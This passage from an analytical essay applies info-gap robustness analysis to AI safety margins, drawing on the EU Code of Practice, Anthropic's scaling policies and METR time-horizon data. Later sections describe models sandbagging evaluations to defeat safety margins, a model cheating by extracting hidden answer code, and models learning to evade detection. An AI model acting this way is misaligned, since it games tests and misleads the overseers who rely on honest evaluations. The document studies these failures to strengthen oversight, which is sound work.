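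In 1972, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta measured the robustness of a first step by the share of acceptable long-run outcomes it kept open. They noted that this was equivalent to Laplace's rule with acceptable outcomes worth 1 and all others worth 0. Sniedovich cites the same work as an existing method that actually maximizes the range of satisfactory outcomes. So if Schwartz and colleagues adopted this method to keep their promise, they would be treating all the outcomes as equally likely.

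Spreading the weights over probability distributions instead of futures does not obviously help. Suppose an analyst gives equal probability to two claims, that the chance of a flood is 10 per cent and that it is 30 per cent. The analyst's overall probability of a flood is then 20 per cent, the kind of single figure the method was meant to avoid. Mogensen and Thorstad trace this objection to the statistician Leonard Savage.

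They suggest that the weights need not be probabilities. A probability distribution covers possibilities of which exactly one is true. But on one view of weak evidence, no single figure between 10 and 30 per cent is correct, and the right response is the whole range. On that view, giving weights to the figures in the range does not mean saying how likely each one is to be correct.

Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this answer is. Users of these methods often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests there is a correct figure. The answer also does not work for futures, because exactly one will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find it harder to avoid the charge that measuring the share of futures implicitly introduces probability.

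Info-gap theory avoids this charge because it measures a distance rather than counting futures. The bakery's owner can calculate that the oven tolerates an error of 1.0 without giving any weight to the growth rates inside or outside that range. But without counting, the owner can no longer prefer the more robust option on the grounds that it works in more futures, and it may work in fewer. The owner can treat the distance as a guide to success only if one option's success set contains the other's, or if the owner has some belief about which errors are likely.

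The suggested answer rarely helps when the unknown in an info-gap analysis is a distribution. In the spring example, forces above the assumed maximum occur with some real frequency that the engineer does not know. One of the distributions in the set is closest to the truth.

### Why aim for good enough?

Someone who accepts the case for robustness could still be a robust optimiser, choosing the option that remains best over the widest range. Mogensen and Thorstad use voting theory to argue against this. They treat each probability distribution that fits the evidence as a voter. Robust optimising is then like plurality voting, in which each voter names one favourite, while robust satisficing is like approval voting, in which each voter approves every acceptable candidate.

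Plurality voting can split a majority. Suppose 60 per cent of voters prefer a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies, and 40 per cent prefer a tax alone, so the combined policy wins. If the ballot instead offers two versions of the combined policy, with larger and smaller subsidies, its supporters may divide 30–30, and the tax alone wins. Under approval voting, most of the combined policy's supporters would approve both versions. The problem is worse for decisions than for elections, because an analyst can divide almost any policy into as many versions as they like.

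The same thing can happen in an info-gap analysis. Suppose the bakery's owner finds a second possible site, where the profit would be 1.9 + 8.1u instead of 2 + 8u. Both sites have a predicted profit of 10. The table shows how large an error in the growth estimate each option can tolerate.

| Option | Still earns at least 5 | Still the best of the original two | Still the best of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
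| Shop, first site | 0.625 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Shop, second site | 0.617 | – | 0 |
| Oven | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

With two options, a robust optimiser would open the shop. Adding a second, almost identical site leaves every option with zero robustness, because the first site is slightly better when growth is below 1 per cent and the second is slightly better when growth is above that. The satisficing figures for the original options do not change.

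This protection depends on a fixed requirement. Robust Decision Making usually defines "good enough" as low regret, which compares each option with the best one available, so adding an option can change which of the others count as good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer an absolute threshold. They add that an unavoidable catastrophe is still a catastrophe. Info-gap theory already uses an absolute threshold, as long as the decision maker does not change the requirement when new options appear.

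Mogensen and Thorstad compare only two voting systems and say that others, which also need no threshold, might be better than both. Maximin and expected utility also avoid split votes, because they too score each option without reference to the rest. Avoiding split votes is therefore a reason to prefer robust satisficing to robust optimising, but not a reason to measure robustness by distance from an estimate.

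## How margins are set for frontier AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Its safety margin is the distance between what it appears able to do and a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Suppose a developer tests a model in January and concludes that it could not give an amateur much help in making a biological weapon. The developer could go wrong in four ways:

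- Training continues, and the model crosses the threshold before the next test in July.
- The testers prompted the model badly or gave it too few tools, so it could already do more than it showed. This difference is the elicitation gap.
- After the model's release, users connect it to better software or train it further on specialist data.
- The model does cross the threshold, and the safeguards that the developer relies on are weaker than the developer believes.

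Something like the last of these has already happened. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a disclosure by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The chats ran without these filters for eleven months, and when Anthropic found out, it judged that the risk had been higher than it had reported in February. A wider margin on the model's test scores would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the safeguards. As with the beam whose load and strength are both uncertain, a single margin must be larger when it covers several kinds of error.

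### What the EU asks for

Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI is general-purpose AI) agree to keep a safety margin. They first divide each serious risk into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing for a margin that is "appropriate" and takes account of three things:

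- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in the model after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation or a bad record of similar assessments
- failures of the safeguards, which people might get around, switch off or subvert

This provision covers all four errors listed above but contains no number, unit or formula. A signatory could express the margin in test points, months, computing power or the chance of a disaster. A template for company safety frameworks from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also calls for "appropriate safety margins" (METR, 2025).

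One reason to leave the number out is that a margin that suits a biology test may make no sense for cyberattacks. The Code's main protection against abuse is its rule on timing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose how much risk they will accept but must define their criteria in advance, so they cannot relax them just before a release. Such a rule would have helped the bakery's owner, who could make either option win by choosing the required profit late. It is less clear whether developers must also fix the size of the margin in advance. If they need not, a developer under pressure could leave the tiers alone and shrink the margin.

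The *Code of Practice for GPAI* also requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a report before they put a model on the market. The report must detail their margins and the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The second requirement is close to the question an info-gap analyst asks, although a developer can answer it in words.

### The sixfold buffer and what replaced it

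Anthropic once had a numerical margin, a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which it included in its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so a developer who triples the computing power and makes the algorithms three times as efficient increases it ninefold. A model that passed its tests was supposed to be far enough from the threshold that a sixfold increase in effective compute would not take it across.

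The policy also called for new tests after every fourfold increase. A model that had barely passed could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still have a factor of 1.5 left to cover poor elicitation and other errors. Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts.

A year later Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not confidently predict one. Staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting for step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought this posed minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that numerical predictions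 might become necessary later.

The October 2024 version of the policy dropped the sixfold figure and a rule about spending 1 per cent of compute on elicitation. Testers would instead match the effort they expected from an adversary and estimate informally how further scaling would affect the results. They also had to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its change log that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for confident predictions about the precise buffer. The company also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

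Anthropic was honest to drop the sixfold buffer, since nobody could verify the number. But the buffer gave outsiders something to check, and when Anthropic checked, it discovered that its tests fell short. A company's failure to stay "sufficiently far" from a threshold is much harder to detect.

Other developers also used effective compute to decide when to test. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It called these tests early-warning evaluations because they were meant to detect danger before a model reached a critical level. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Both companies have since rewritten these documents.

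Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February and still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December. The policy has no numerical buffer between a model and a threshold, and it defines most thresholds in words. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

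Anthropic has replaced its fixed schedule of tests with a schedule of reports. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, it also analyses that model separately. If it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

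| Margin or trigger | Unit | Measured from | Reason for its size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's buffer, 2023–24 | 6 times the effective compute | The tested model | Larger than the fourfold test interval, but no method could confirm it |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports, 2026 | 3 to 6 months | The previous report | Allows time for a thorough analysis |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold, 2026 | Twice the rate of progress | The pace without significant help from AI | Meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement |
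| EU Code of Practice | None specified | The developer's own risk assessment | Must be "appropriate" |

A margin in months protects less as progress speeds up. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate of progress would make it grow 81-fold. Over six months, it would grow threefold at the normal pace and ninefold at the doubled pace. The old buffer would have lasted about ten months at the normal pace and five at the doubled pace. A six-month gap between reports would fit within that buffer at the normal pace but would be too long at the doubled pace, unless a new model triggered an extra analysis.

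Anthropic has found one way to be cautious without a numerical margin. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. This approach is sensible when the precaution adds little burden, but a developer would be much less willing to stop training a model merely because it could not rule out a danger.

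The consequences of using up a margin have also changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The current version separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace. Even if that is right, a margin gives less protection when using it up no longer leads to a definite response.

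### A threshold at twice the normal pace

Unlike the other thresholds, which are defined only in words, the threshold for AI research includes numbers. It is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the company sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. For this second test, automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

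In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's figures, 1.5 per cent below the threshold of 2. If the estimate of the normal pace were 5 per cent too high, the true factor would be 2.07.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this "early warning threshold". Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, reached the opposite conclusion about the situation by November. Her *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research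 right now* (2026) relies on the finding that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before.

On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because expectations count towards meeting the threshold.

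The closest thing this threshold has to a margin is that it counts expected acceleration. As Zinner explains, by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind that progress is already over. Anthropic has admitted in its filings that it noticed a significant past acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders cannot judge the forecasts, some of which Anthropic kept out of METR's public account. Anthropic also does not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

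How early a threshold is reached also depends on whether it measures researchers' productivity or overall progress. Cotra estimates that for AI to double the overall pace of progress, algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so speeding up their work alone has a limited effect. If labour and experiments matter equally, their work would have to go about four to nine times as fast, and perhaps ten times as fast once the easier discoveries have been made. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, a company that set its threshold at twice the productivity of its researchers would reach it long before one that set it at twice the pace of progress. Anthropic's wording was ambiguous on this until April 2026, when the company clarified that it meant progress.

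In July 2026 Anthropic revised the threshold again and acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold is now not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic argues that such a trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration. This reasoning is fair, but a company that can revise its own threshold can also change its safety margin without changing its models.

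### From test scores to harm

An engineer can calculate the stress in a beam from its load, and tests show the stress at which the material fails. To set a margin the same way for an AI model, a developer needs a validated capability model, meaning a tested relation between test scores and real-world harm. Without one, nobody can tell whether a ten-point margin on a test is large or small.

Suppose a dangerous project has 20 steps, an error at any step can ruin it, and a test measures how often the model gets a single step right. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of completing the project is the single-step success rate raised to the power of 20.

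| Success rate on one step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising the test score from 80 to 85 per cent adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of success, while raising it from 90 to 95 per cent adds 24. A developer who always stops five points short of the threshold would therefore keep very different margins in the two cases. If users can spot and repair the model's mistakes, the whole table is wrong, because projects succeed at much lower scores.

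To relate a model's test score to human success with its help, researchers would first give volunteers a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task and compare those who use the model with those who do not. (The EU's Code lists these "human uplift studies" among its examples of evaluation methods.) They would repeat this with models of different ability and fit a curve from test score to human success. Then they would use the curve to predict the results for a new model before running the trial. If the predictions were accurate, the developer could base the size of the margin on their typical error.

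The final step, from success in a trial to harm in the world, would remain poorly supported because it depends on how many people would try, whether they could get the materials, and how well the safeguards held. Engineers can load a beam until it breaks, and aircraft designers could check their safety factor of 1.5 against years of flying, but nobody can run an equivalent test with a pandemic. Signatories of the Code must still estimate the probability and severity of harm, though they may use words such as "moderate" or "critical".

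The tests are also becoming less informative. Once a model gets nearly everything right, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability, so the distance to any higher threshold is unknown. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this had happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability by the summer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the same capabilities as getting harder to measure.

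### How far to trust the risk estimates

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as "very low". METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this rating. By August Anthropic had raised the rating to "low", which METR accepted for the July models. Anthropic had also raised its rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

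METR had far better access than most outsiders but could not resolve the uncertainty either. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to put it together. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to take the conclusion largely on trust.

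Some of the limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concern the assumptions behind any margin. Models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, they may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and relevant capabilities could change suddenly with scale. In 2024 the company had accepted the lack of a proven buffer partly because capabilities were improving smoothly. If capabilities can jump, a model that seemed safely below a threshold may cross it.

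The difficulties go beyond one company. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation. They note that most AI risk standards predate frontier AI and were written for narrower systems, and that newer safety practices often fit badly with established risk management or may even undermine it. They distinguish problems where experts disagree about the science, problems where AI practice conflicts with established methods, and problems where people agree on what to do but fail to do it. The missing relation between scores and harm is mainly a problem of the first kind, and leaving filters off for eleven months is mainly one of the third.

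Ziosi and colleagues find that a frontier model's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the systems around it, but that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A developer can therefore have a generous margin against the scenarios on its list and none against the rest. Ziosi and colleagues deliberately propose no solutions.

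These frameworks may therefore imply more confidence than anyone should have. Both the Code and Anthropic's policy acknowledge the uncertainty, but a developer still has to decide whether to release a model. Judging the risk acceptable "with an appropriate margin" assumes that somebody knows roughly how large the errors could be.

The Code refers to the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which developers could measure by recording numerical predictions of what each model will be able to do and how well its safeguards will hold, then publishing the errors. The record so far is short and not encouraging. It includes an acceleration that Anthropic noticed only in hindsight and a risk rating that the company had to revise because its filters were off.

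## An info-gap analysis of an AI safety margin

Ziosi and colleagues say that developers often leave out the safety margin required by the EU's Code when they apply their capability thresholds. Info-gap analysis is one way to add a margin without using probabilities. It suits a risk such as losing control of an AI system, for which Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data.

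### Proposals to plan for many futures

Other methods for severe uncertainty have the same attraction. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, recommends Robust Decision Making, which tests strategies against hundreds of simulated futures. Policies based on a single forecast tend to fail either because people cannot agree on the forecast and do nothing, or because they agree on it and are unprepared when it turns out wrong. Mengesha thinks that developers' current policies control each company's releases well but would work poorly in a crisis that involved more than one company or type of risk, such as a cyberattack that disables a research laboratory's biosafety systems.

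Mengesha proposes a public registry. A government body would write a set of scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan in advance. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organization would do and what resources it had set aside. Companies might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

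Part of the argument comes from experiments in which players pay into a common fund to avert a climate disaster. When the players do not know where the danger point is, they stop cooperating, even though they would all prefer the cooperative outcome. A vague threshold gives each AI company an excuse to wait for the others, though AI companies may not behave like players in a climate game.

Some researchers have kept probabilities and tried to estimate them better. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that breaks an attack into a chain of events, uses benchmark scores to help estimate how AI changes each one, and combines the results into an overall figure. Researchers have applied it to nine cybersecurity risks. Info-gap analysis doesn't require a probability for every event or a large set of simulated futures, but it addresses a narrower question, such as which of two testing plans can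 tolerate more error.

### Two hypothetical plans

METR measures AI models by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Because horizons have grown exponentially, doublings are a convenient unit. A 40-hour horizon is two doublings below a 160-hour horizon.

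Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model needs stronger safeguards by the time its horizon reaches 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The developer is considering two plans:

- Plan A brings in the safeguards when a test shows a horizon of 40 hours, two doublings below the danger point. The developer tests every four months.
- Plan B waits until a test shows about 75 hours, 1.1 doublings below the danger point, but the developer tests every month.

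Plan A restricts the model sooner, and plan B requires four times as many tests.

Let M be the margin in doublings, e the elicitation gap in doublings, r the growth in doublings per month, and t the number of months between tests. With the worst timing, a model scores just below the trigger and then improves for t months before the next test. By then, its true horizon is e + rt doublings above the trigger, so the plan works if e + rt is at most M.

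The developer trusts neither e nor r. If each could be wrong by up to a fraction α, the worst case is that both are too low by that fraction, and the plan works as long as (1 + α)(e + rt) ≤ M. The robustness is therefore

α̂ = M/(e + rt) − 1.

This is again a safety factor minus one, where the factor is the margin divided by the amount of it the developer expects to use up.

An elicitation gap of 0.5 doublings means that the model can manage tasks about 41 per cent longer than the test shows. If horizons double every 7 months, plan A should use 0.5 + 4/7, or about 1.07, of its 2 doublings. The gap and the growth in horizons could both be about 87 per cent larger than estimated before the plan failed.

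| Doubling time | Elicitation gap | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.71 | A |
| 3.6 months | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.41 | B |
| 3.6 months | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.02 | A, barely |

All three rows follow from setting the two robustness formulas equal, which gives e = 2.67r. Plan A is therefore more robust when the elicitation gap is larger than the growth expected in 2.67 months. A wide margin protects better against ability that the test missed, while frequent tests protect better against fast growth. At a doubling time of 7 months, 2.67 months of growth is 0.38 doublings, so plan A is more robust with a gap of 0.5. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it is 0.74 doublings, so plan A is more robust with a gap of 0.8 but not with a gap of 0.5.

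### Why the doubling time changed

Both doubling times in the example come from METR. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in METR's original data, released in March 2025, horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. The exact figure is 196 days, or about six and a half months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Some of the change comes from the choice of period, because progress since 2023 has been faster than the average since 2019. Some comes from a change in the tasks. In January 2026 METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new set, the estimated horizons of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while that of the newer GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. These revisions make the trend steeper, although the models had not changed.

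The table shows what each estimate would mean for the two plans, with an elicitation gap of 0.5.

| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Robustness of A | Robustness of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, original tasks | 196 days | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Since 2023, expanded tasks | 131 days | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Since 2024, expanded tasks | 89 days | 0.07 | 0.31 |
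| November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 0.24 | 0.41 |

The second and third rows cover the same period and mostly the same models, but changing the tasks turned a near-tie into a clear lead for plan B. The ranking reverses at a doubling time of 162 days, just above METR's 95 per cent interval of 107 to 161 days for the third row.

Progress had also sped up on the original tasks. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The research group Epoch AI found acceleration on three other measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in those subjects, which makes it easier to train models on them with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

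*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the November estimate uses another set of tasks, some of them longer and more open-ended. The November estimate is still the better nominal estimate for a plan that starts now, because the average behind the older figure includes earlier years when developers trained models differently.

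Time horizons could also be doubling faster than every 3.6 months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its autumn assessment of Anthropic, found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The top of that interval is 50 per cent above the central estimate. METR's assessment used a different measure of capability, but if the growth of time horizons is equally uncertain, they might be doubling every 2.4 months. Plan A would then need 2.17 doublings and fail, even if its elicitation estimate was right, while Plan B would need 0.92 and hold.

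### What the developer learns

To do the calculation, the developer has to state assumptions that would stay hidden if it only called the margin "appropriate". An outside expert cannot say much about whether a margin is appropriate, but can argue that an elicitation gap of 0.5 doublings is too small and see how a larger one would affect each plan.

The analysis also shows the value of testing more often. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, testing every two months instead of every four would raise plan A's robustness from 0.24 to 0.89. To reach the same robustness while still testing every four months, the developer would need a margin of about 3.05 doublings, which would mean introducing the safeguards at 19 hours instead of 40. A developer that dislikes early restrictions therefore has a strong reason to pay for more tests.

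However, METR's testing usually takes at least one to two weeks, including six runs of the model on each task and a human review of any runs in which it may have cheated. The developer then needs more time to put the safeguards in place. Both delays add to t in the formula. With a total delay of one month, the robustness falls to 0.06 for plan A and 0.04 for plan B. Plan B is more robust than plan A only if the total delay is less than about 26 days, so a developer who prefers plan B should have the safeguards ready before the test.

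As with the two pumps in the earlier example, neither plan is safe in every case where the other is. Leaving delays aside, plan A is safe whenever plan B is if the doubling time is longer than 3.33 months, whatever the elicitation gap, and the reverse is true if the doubling time is shorter. The estimated doubling time is 3.6 months, which favours plan A, but plan B is more robust at an elicitation gap of 0.5 because growth only 8 per cent faster than estimated would bring the doubling time below 3.33 months. Someone who was sure that the doubling time would stay above 3.33 months should choose plan A and ignore the robustness figures.

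### The danger point and the unit

The 160-hour danger point is invented, and info-gap analysis cannot supply a real one. The result depends heavily on it. Suppose the triggers stay at 40 and 75 hours but the danger begins at 130. At a doubling time of 3.6 months and an elicitation gap of 0.5, plan A's robustness drops to 0.06 and plan B's to 0.03, which reverses their order. If the danger begins at 80 hours, both plans fail even when the other estimates are right. The developer could treat the danger point as a third uncertain quantity, but would then have to say how wrong it might be, and there is little basis for that without a known relation between test scores and harm.

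A horizon at 50 per cent success may not be the relevant one either. An attacker who can try many times needs a model that succeeds only occasionally, while a model running a power station unsupervised would have to succeed almost always. METR does not report a horizon at 99 per cent because measuring it would take many more tasks. The analyst also cannot calculate it by treating attempts as independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so repeated attempts would help an attacker only with the last group.

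A doubling also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as their length grows from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as a temperature scale does. If so, a margin of two doublings may be large at one level of ability and small at another.

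The tasks themselves may be the wrong ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does real work inside those companies. At 80 per cent success, the METR-based estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Both gaps exceed five doublings. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In its November update, according to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful.

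If the danger depends on messy work or good judgement, a software horizon probably makes a model look closer to the danger point than it is, and both plans would add safeguards too early. But models may be further ahead in some other dangerous skill than in software, and both plans would add safeguards against that skill too late.

### How large the errors could be

An elicitation gap of 0.5 is not an absurd estimate, judging by METR's records. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks under both systems. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 9.2 minutes under the old system and 6.0 under the new one, a difference of 0.6 doublings. The other four models differed by less, and some of the variation was noise. But both systems were ordinary test set-ups, and a determined user with months to experiment might get more out of a model than either did.

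The measurements also have statistical uncertainty. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of METR's interval was 2.3 times the estimate, or 1.2 doublings above it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) considers possible errors in the human completion times on which the scale depends. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The speed of progress on METR's scale is thus better established than any one model's position on it, and it may be wrong to assume equal fractional errors for e and r.

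If the developer raises e to 1.2 to allow for a model at the top of such an interval, plan A needs 2.31 doublings and plan B needs 1.48 at a doubling time of 3.6 months, so both fail even with no further error. To tolerate a 50 per cent error in both estimates, the developer would need a margin of 2.2 doublings with monthly tests or 3.5 with tests every four months. These required margins are more useful to know than which original plan is slightly better.

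Some measurement problems are too large for any practical margin to cover. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11.3 hours if those attempts were counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes. The lowest and highest figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart. METR considered none of them robust, and relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly more capable than its rivals.

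Both triggers depend on long tasks, which are the hardest to measure. METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable on the task set it introduced in January, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues' newer tasks extend the range and put the best public models at about 27 hours, still well short of 40 or 75 hours. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 80 hours would take 8,000 hours of skilled work.

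### Jumps, unlisted risks and hidden ability

The formula assumes that ability grows smoothly between tests. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a case in which it may not have. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. That is an increase of about 1.3 doublings, compared with the 0.7 expected from a doubling time of 3.6 months. Monthly tests help little against a step of this size. If one fell between two of plan B's tests, the model would pass the danger point by about 0.7 doublings. Under plan A, after six more weeks of ordinary growth, it would pass by about 0.2.

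The step may have been smaller than it looked, since the interval for the second model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January Cotra forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought this was much too low. Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, which is close to the original forecast, although the tasks were different. A developer who reset a margin after every surprising result would often be reacting to noise.

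An analyst can add jumps to the model as a third source of error, but they need a scale of their own, such as the largest step on record. If the best estimate of a jump is zero, a set based on fractional error will never include one, just as the earlier model of the spring never included an overload. A simpler precaution is to test every new AI model before anyone inside or outside the company uses it, instead of testing on a fixed schedule.

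The calculation does not cover risks that nobody has listed. Enlarging the sets adds more values of e and r, but never a new kind of danger. A model could stay far below the trigger on software tasks while becoming very good at manipulating people. Ziosi and colleagues argue that safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release, cannot rule out unknown risks, so relying on them may create a false sense of safety. A robustness figure could do the same, perhaps more easily because it is shorter.

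The elicitation gap can also arise because a model deliberately underperforms in tests, rather than through an honest mistake by the testers, and the model can then make the gap arbitrarily large. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, plan A can absorb a gap of 0.89 doublings and plan B one of 0.82. A model that made its horizon look half as long would create a gap of one doubling and defeat both plans as they stand. Testing more often could make up for that, but not for a horizon that looked a quarter as long, because that gap of two doublings would use up plan A's whole margin.

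The developer needs separate evidence that the model is not holding back. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not holding back. Later models may not provide such evidence. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR was somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was easy to see, because OpenAI would then probably notice anything worse. METR might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. The developer should use the margin calculation only when it has independent grounds for thinking that the model is not holding back.

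### Stress test or false precision?

One argument against publishing a robustness figure is that people will trust it too much. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and look more exact than they are, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. A board may read "robustness 0.41" as meaning that the plan is 41 per cent safer than necessary, although the danger point was a guess. The figure is also easy to manipulate. A developer who wanted to avoid early restrictions could estimate the elicitation gap at 0.5 instead of 0.8 and report that plan B was more robust, and no outsider could prove the estimate wrong.

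Leaving out the numbers does not remove these problems. A developer who calls a margin "appropriate" relies on the same guesses without disclosing them, and is just as free to make convenient ones. The worked example also showed two practical weaknesses that a description in words could easily have missed, and neither finding depends on very precise numbers. A delay of 26 days cancels plan B's advantage, and the uncertainty in a single test can be larger than its whole margin.

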